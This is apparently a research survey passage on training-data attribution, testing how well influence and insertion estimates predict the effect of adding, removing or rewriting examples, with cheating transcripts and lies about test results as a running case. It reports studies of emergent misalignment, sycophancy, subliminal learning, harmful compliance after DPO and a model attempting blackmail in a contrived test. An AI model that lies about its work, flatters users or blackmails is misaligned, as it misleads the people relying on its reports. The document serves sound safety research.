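*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on practical tasks, including choosing training data and tracing facts to their source. No method was best on every task, and simpler tools such as keyword search often matched or beat them.

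In one test, they fine-tuned models on 5,473 factual examples. In some of these, they had consistently replaced the right answer with a wrong one, such as Google instead of Microsoft. They collected new questions for which the model always gave the planted wrong answer, and ranked the training examples by their influence on those answers. Then they removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each planted fact and retrained. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Representation similarity compares the model's internal activations on two texts, and LESS is a gradient method that accounts for Adam's scaling.

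| Ranking method | Planted examples found in the top 50 | Wrong answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 31% | 27% |
| Representation similarity | 63% | 20% |
| Dot product of gradients | 23% | 33% |
| Gradient similarity | 63% | 1% |
| LESS | 49% | 23% |

Gradient similarity is the dot product of two gradients after rescaling them to the same length. It found almost exactly the same share of the planted examples as representation similarity. Removing the examples it chose nearly eliminated the wrong answers, but removing those chosen by representation similarity left a fifth of the wrong answers. A method can therefore find relevant examples without finding the ones with the largest effect.

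This was even clearer on an older benchmark. Each fact had ten supporting passages, and keyword search ranked 87% of them in its top 50, compared with 4% for LESS. Yet Llama-3.1-8B still answered 39% of questions correctly after retraining without the ten passages that keyword search chose, and only 29% after retraining without the ten that LESS chose.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. The results are averages over five rounds of answering, which don't measure the variation between training runs. This variation may help explain why, in a similar test with unsafe examples, filtering made some models less safe. The test with planted answers also lacks a control run in which the researchers removed random examples. They chose questions that the original model always got wrong, so a retrained model might have got some of them right whichever examples they removed.

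Jiao and colleagues also ran a test closer to add-in retraining. They compared models fine-tuned with and without the whole set of facts that contained the planted errors, which showed the set's combined effect in a way that leaving out examples one at a time could not. Adding the set raised the share of new questions given the planted wrong answers from 2% to 9% for Pythia-1B and from 2% to 44% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of right answers rose from 24% to 29% for Pythia but fell from 86% to 37% for Llama. Part of the difference between the models may be due to the smaller batches in the Llama runs, which meant more updates.

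The data selection tests are also relevant because they compare ways of choosing which examples to add. The researchers took a model with about 1 billion parameters after 30,000 training steps, chose a tenth of a pool of a million texts, and trained on the chosen texts for 200 more steps. One method scored each text by training on it for one step and measuring the change in loss on a reference task, much as an insertion estimate does. Training on its choices gave an average accuracy of 50.36% across seven other tasks, compared with 49.83% for random texts, 50.26% for keyword search, and 50.63% for a classifier that picks out educational text.

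Repeating a run with another seed changed the average by no more than 0.1 points, so the one-step scores did help. They were less useful than a simple judgement of the texts' quality, but the comparison is a little unfair to the one-step scores, since they were chosen to improve the reference task rather than the seven tasks the researchers measured.

Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse on three target tests after fine-tuning on examples selected by gradient similarity than it did on average after fine-tuning on random examples.

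### Further training as a reference

Someone who downloads a finished model often can't repeat its training. Wei and colleagues argue that such a person should measure how sensitive the model is to an example instead of how much the example contributed to it. They propose continuing to train the model with and without the example, which is a form of branch retraining from the final parameters.

This is a better reference when the two updated models are compared with each other, as in an insertion estimate, instead of with the original model. Averaging over 100 random data orders also improves it, although most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20.

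An example's effect depends on the batch it falls in, which adds further noise. To deal with this, they subtracted a small part of the example's loss from every batch instead of leaving the example out of one. Over one pass through the data, these parts add up to approximately the weight the example would have had.

In some datasets, subtracting the result of training on all the data left an error that was the same for every example but varied from one pass to the next. For their main results, they therefore subtracted the average result over all the leave-out runs instead. This is enough for comparing examples, but it removes any effect they share. An insertion estimate is supposed to include that shared effect, so the branch without the sample remains the right baseline.

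They used this reference to test eight attribution methods on four tabular datasets, one image dataset and one dataset of film-review sentences. On the tabular datasets, the dot product of two gradients was among the closest matches to the reference at the start of further training, but it became less accurate as training went on. Influence functions that used curvature were steadier and sometimes improved with more training, but they never matched the reference as closely as the dot product did at its best. This supports using one-step estimates for the short-term effects of further training.

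The estimates matched retraining much less closely for images and text. In the text dataset, nearly all of the 50 training sentences tested had effects close to zero, but one or two had large effects. Whichever test sentence the researchers measured, the largest effects usually came from the same two training examples: the negative phrase "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and the positive phrase "a fresh infusion". A method that ranks typical examples well could still miss rare ones like these.

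On two of the table datasets, Wei and colleagues compared the same gradient methods with leave-out retraining from scratch and found almost no correlation. Methods that match branch retraining reasonably well can therefore fail to predict the results of leave-out retraining. An insertion estimate predicts how one checkpoint will respond, so this failure doesn't refute it, but the estimate shouldn't be presented as the effect on a model trained from scratch.

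Their experiments left out examples that the models had already trained on, but they point out that researchers could also use further training to study unseen data. Unseen examples may even be easier to measure, because a model that has already fitted an example closely may not be very sensitive to it. How long to continue training is an open question. The effect may be too small to measure after too few steps, and the result no longer describes the original model after too many.

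### A practical test of an insertion estimate

A developer could test insertion estimates for cheating transcripts by training branches from several checkpoints. Before starting any branches, the developer would compute and record an estimate for each transcript at each checkpoint. Then, as in the earlier 100-step comparison, the developer would train one branch on the real batches that followed, one on the same batches with the transcript added to the first, and one with a gradient-matched control text added instead. An honest repair of the same program, with a similar length and the same reward, would make a good control.

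The difference in m between the transcript branch and the unaltered branch is the total effect of the insertion, which is the number to compare with the estimate. The difference between the transcript branch and the control branch shows how much of that effect comes from the cheating itself. If the transcript and the control both raise m by 0.004, the estimate may be accurate, but it is not evidence that the cheating made the model more likely to lie.

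The developer should measure m after one update, ten updates and 100 updates. If the estimate came from taking a real optimizer step, the result after one update should match it exactly, so that measurement only checks the code. If the estimate came from a dot product, the first measurement also tests the approximation. The later measurements show how long the estimate remains useful.

Inserting several transcripts at once makes the effect easier to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.0028 between paired branches, detecting an effect of 0.001 takes about 63 pairs. If four similar transcripts together have an effect of 0.004, the same formula gives about four pairs, but it underestimates the number needed when there are so few, so ten would be safer. The developer should use groups of different sizes, such as one, four and 16, to test whether the effects add up. Groups of distinct transcripts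 are better than repeated copies, because a result with copies could depend on the details of a single text.

Testing ten transcripts or groups at each of the three sizes, at three checkpoints and with ten data orders, requires 900 branches with transcripts and 900 with controls. Each combination of checkpoint and data order also needs one unaltered branch, which adds 30. At 100 updates per branch, the total is 183,000 updates, or about 18 complete runs of 10,000 updates. A smaller test with single transcripts at one checkpoint would take 210 branches and 21,000 updates, or about two complete runs, but it could detect only the larger effects.

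For each checkpoint and group size, the developer can then calculate the rank correlation between the estimates and the measured effects, and count how often their signs agree. If the estimates work for groups of 16 but the effects of single transcripts are too small to distinguish from noise, the test supports claims about groups but not about single transcripts. If the ranking is right at two checkpoints and wrong at the third, the developer shouldn't rely on an estimate from a checkpoint where nobody has run the branches.

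## From a change in probability to a change in behaviour

A developer can use training branches to confirm that an insertion estimate predicts the change in m. But a developer worried about deception often has to use an m that is only the log-probability of one particular lie. How much they can learn about deception from the estimate then depends on how closely that log-probability is related to deception.

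### Choosing a behaviour measure

Let m be the log-probability of the answer "Yes, every test passes" when a user asks about a program that the model failed to repair. The model could tell the same lie in many other words. Suppose this wording accounts for 10% of its lies. If adding a simulated transcript to the training batch makes this wording 10% more likely and every other wording 2% less likely, m rises by 0.095 but the rate of lying falls by 0.8%.

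A rise in m may also have little to do with dishonesty. The transcript might make the model more likely to write about tests at all, or to claim success whether or not it succeeded. The developer can separate these effects by measuring two answers in two situations. The table gives an invented result.

| Change in log-probability | Repair failed | Repair succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| "Every test passes" | +0.010 | +0.009 |
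| "Some tests still fail" | +0.006 | +0.006 |
| Difference | +0.004 | +0.003 |

Taking the difference removes the general effect on writing about tests. Most of the remainder is a tendency to claim success in both situations, and only 0.001 is specific to failed repairs. A model that claims success more often will still give more false reports, but it hasn't learned to lie when it fails.

The effect on how often the model lies depends on how often it lied before. If the model chooses between these two answers and lies with probability p, a difference of 0.004 raises p by about 0.004 × p × (1 − p). The increase is about 0.001 when p is 0.5, but only 0.00004 when p is 0.01.

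*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses this kind of contrast to study sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. Each prompt contains a biography of a user who states an opinion, and a question with two possible answers, one of which agrees with the user. The researchers measured sycophancy as the probability of the agreeing answer divided by the combined probability of both answers. They also recorded the combined probability, which would fall if the model gave other responses instead.

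Averaging over many prompts makes m less dependent on one wording, but longer target answers can make m worse. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, traced models' preferences for particular animals to the models' training data. EK-FAC gave a stronger signal when the target reply was just the animal's name than when it was a full answer mentioning the animal, probably because most words in a full answer are unrelated to the preference.

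### The bias towards shared words

A measure based on one text also favours samples that share its words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the most influential examples in language tasks often overlap heavily with the test text. The estimate can still be right about m, since training on a text that contains "every test passes" does make that phrase more likely. The problem is the choice of m. A developer who writes both the transcript and the target lie can easily reuse the same phrases, so it is safer to measure lies about another subject, such as whether the model sent an email.

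Sindlinger and colleagues measured how often influence methods pick out training data with a known property. One property was the agreement between "boy" and "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, since it had probably learned these from the sentences the second model never saw. Then they ranked the training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

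For sentences such as "There are few cars", the best method reached 86%. It reached at most 51% for two other grammatical patterns and 30% for words like "himself". For facts, it reached 35% in a model trained on openly licensed text and 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia. Keyword search scored 100% on "himself", presumably because it only had to match the word, but did worse than the influence methods on facts and on two of the grammatical patterns.

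These rankings already subtracted each sentence's influence on an incorrect test item from its influence on the correct one. Without the subtraction, the methods did about as well on facts but couldn't reliably find the sentences with words like "himself".

In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% had no finite verb, like the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

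These figures are not error rates, because a sentence that lacks the property, such as "The boy hurt his knee", may still help a model learn when to use "himself". The study used small models and a single training seed.

### Replacing the text with a concept

Kowal and colleagues avoid relying on one text's wording by measuring a concept inside the model. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in these activations. A researcher can find one by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the activations of texts that show a trait from those of texts that don't. If a(x) is the list of activations for text x, and v is the direction, the behaviour measure becomes

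m = v · a(x)

Concept Influence puts the gradient of this m into the influence function. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) set a precedent for this by studying which training examples matter for learning such directions.

The same m works for an insertion estimate, but the result still depends on the text x, so the developer should average over several texts. The developer should also check that adding v to the model's activations produces the trait, because a probe can detect something that only accompanies the trait. Even if v passes this check, the estimate can be misleading if the update changes how the model represents deception but not how often it deceives.

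With some rough approximations, Concept Influence reduces to a score called projection difference:

v · (a(training response) − a(model's own response))

An even simpler score, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own response. If a transcript scores 2.3 along the direction for deception and the model's own response to the same prompt scores 2.0, the projection difference is 0.3 and the vector filter gives 2.3. The high filter score is misleading here because the model already writes almost the same way.

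Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with projection difference and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, not counting the time to approximate the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues point out that the first two methods use only the base model, so developers can apply them before any fine-tuning. That makes them suitable for screening simulated samples.

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples had a narrow fault, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such data can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They removed the top-ranked examples, retrained, and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were. Concept Influence beat the ordinary influence function on every dataset. Training on only the top-ranked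 examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, it raised the evil score from about 1% to about 10%.

The vector filter sometimes failed completely when the training data was only distantly related to the trait, as with mistakes in school mathematics, but it did best on a real set of conversations. A model fine-tuned on the 5% of conversations that the filter ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole set, and it scored 0.8 out of 100 for evil, compared with 2.3 for the other model.

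### Removing the top-ranked data

Emergent misalignment is a favourable test because the harmful examples share a clear fault. In July 2026 Rosser and Lee tried to filter out more ordinary behaviours. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear as a result. These included using bold text, giving both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, probes, activation-based scores and a language model judge, then removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples and retrained.

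For most behaviours, filtering the training data was no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% did not reduce how often the model produced one. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. The main exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce.

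To check the methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation-based score | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
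| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

The probe and the judge clearly worked here, so poor methods can't fully explain why filtering failed on the other behaviours. EK-FAC did much worse. With 800 answers per model, its lead over random removal is only about one standard error. It removed slightly more of the risky examples than the activation-based score did, but left twice as much misalignment. Some risky examples must therefore matter more than others, unless the gap comes from differences between training runs.

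### Switching and rewriting responses

Researchers can also change an example instead of removing it. This is especially easy in direct preference optimization (DPO), where each example has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. Training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. At the start of training, switching the two labels exactly reverses the example's gradient, so it changes the update twice as much as removing the example does.

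Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applies both interventions to OLMo 2. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model began to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. When it was asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, it complied 95% of the time, up from 0% before DPO.

The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the new harmful answer and the old refusal across 150 such prompts. They then ranked each training example by how closely the difference in activations between its accepted and rejected responses matched this average. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 examples and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%. Switching the labels on those examples instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, but slightly lowered mathematics performance. Twenty models had written the responses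 in the training data, and removing every example with a response from any of four of these models reduced harmful responses by 84%.

The fault was visible in the top-ranked examples, where the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The probe beat a gradient-based method and a language-model judge when the researchers removed 30,000 examples, but did worse than both at the smallest removal size.

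The same method did little to reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer after a user objected. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although they found no examples of this behaviour in the training data. Removing up to 60,000 examples with Goodfire's method had little effect on this rate.

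The cause seems to have been the models that wrote the responses. In nearly half of the data, Qwen3-32B had written every accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. The sycophancy rate was 12% before DPO. Training on this part of the data alone raised it to 35%, while training on the same part with every label switched lowered it to 0.6%.

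Supervised fine-tuning data has only one response per prompt, but researchers can substitute a response from another model. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* describes fine-tuning the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data. When trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to these prompts, the model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it attempted blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Using OLMo's original responses instead largely removed both traits.

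In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using the OLMo responses for these prompts and the Gemini responses for the rest removed the confusion about dates. Dropping these prompts instead had almost no effect. The same pattern held for blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role play. This evidence is weaker because the blackmail results were noisier and almost every switch the researchers tried affected them. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, barely depended on which model had written the responses.

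Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence scores to decide which responses to change. Their target was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They defined m as the average log-probability of suitable replies to 300 such questions, then selected the 2.5% of training examples that EK-FAC ranked as most helpful to abstention and the 2.5% it ranked as most harmful. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses as abstentions worked much better, as the table of abstention rates on unanswerable questions shows.

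| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting responses to encourage an answer had the opposite effect. The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests, where OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 on a standard test. Deleting the "helpful" examples lowered the score only to 0.825, while rewriting them to comply lowered it to 0.416. Rewriting random examples to comply lowered it to 0.631, which means that much of the effect came from the new text rather than the choice of examples.

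A rewritten response is a hypothetical example, and Luo and colleagues scored some of them as such. At the final checkpoint of the original run, they kept the target and the curvature fixed and exchanged only the example's gradient:

change in influence = −∇m · H⁻¹ × (g_new − g_old)

This uses influence functions to estimate the effect of replacing a training example. Rewriting an example to abstain generally raised its score, and the scores of examples that had worked against abstention went from negative to positive. Retraining moved the models in the predicted direction. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since training on text that declines to answer should teach a model to abstain. The agreement is also between groups of examples, so it doesn't show that any individual score was accurate.

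Adding or replacing examples may have a large effect even when filtering fails. A rewritten example trains the model against the behaviour, which can counteract the remaining examples that a filter would miss. But the success of rewriting doesn't show that insertion estimates for single samples are accurate. These studies changed many examples at once and trained for many updates, and Google DeepMind chose its prompts by guessing which ones might matter.

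### Why filtering fails, and what that means for one sample

The sycophancy results suggest that some traits are spread thinly over the data. If each of 25,000 examples raises m by 0.0001, together they raise it by 2.5. Removing any 2,500 of them lowers m by 0.25, so no ranking can beat random removal. Replacing them with examples that have the opposite effect lowers m by 0.5. A simulated sample from the same source would have an estimated effect of about 0.0001, which looks negligible even though the source as a whole has a large effect. The developer should therefore score many samples from the source and consider how many of them the model would train on.

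**Signals in a few tokens.** Weckbecker and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's unrelated text. In Anthropic's original example, a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences generated by a model that preferred them. Weckbecker and colleagues ranked such data with EK-FAC and compared the effects of training on the top and bottom tenths. When they ranked individual tokens, the difference was between 0.25 and 1.30 times the effect of training on all the data. When they ranked whole sequences by their average token score, three of the nine combinations of model and animal showed no detectable difference. A long transcript's overall estimate can similarly obscure a few important tokens, so scoring tokens separately is worthwhile. This won't help with every trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that filtering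 tokens was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits.

Subliminal learning occurs only when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it share a base model. Google DeepMind considers it an unlikely cause of its results, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters. It could still distort an insertion estimate if a model closely related to the one being trained writes the simulated sample. The developer can check for this by having an unrelated model paraphrase the sample and scoring both versions.

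**Mild examples that filters miss.** A model might learn to lie about its work from many slightly exaggerated reports of success, none of which looks like a lie. The estimated influence of a blatant cheating transcript could then be small because the model has already learned most of the habit from the real data. Scoring a few mildly exaggerated reports as well would show whether they move m in the same direction.

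**An assistant character that the model already knows.** Rosser and Lee favour this explanation for most of the behaviours they studied. OLMo 3 had seen many assistant-like conversations before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on coding problems alone was enough to bring out every behaviour except refusal, though some were weaker. If they are right, almost any competent transcript could raise m at an early checkpoint, so the developer again needs an honest control transcript for comparison. And if a long series of cheating transcripts would eventually move the model to another character, a one-step estimate could be close to zero and fail to predict the change.

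Training on some prompts might produce a trait whatever the responses say. In that case, a cheating transcript and an honest answer to the same prompt should have similar estimated influence. Alternatively, the training prompts might be so unlike the test prompts that the model relies on what it learned in pre-training. Removing training data would then change little, but adding a simulated sample that covers the missing situation could have a larger effect than any real example.

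**Traits fixed in pre-training.** If no fine-tuning data can change a trait, every simulated sample should have an estimate near zero. Estimates would also be small if the trait depended slightly on each of many samples, so one sample can't distinguish the two cases. Training a branch on several thousand samples that oppose the trait could distinguish them, because m should move only in the second case.
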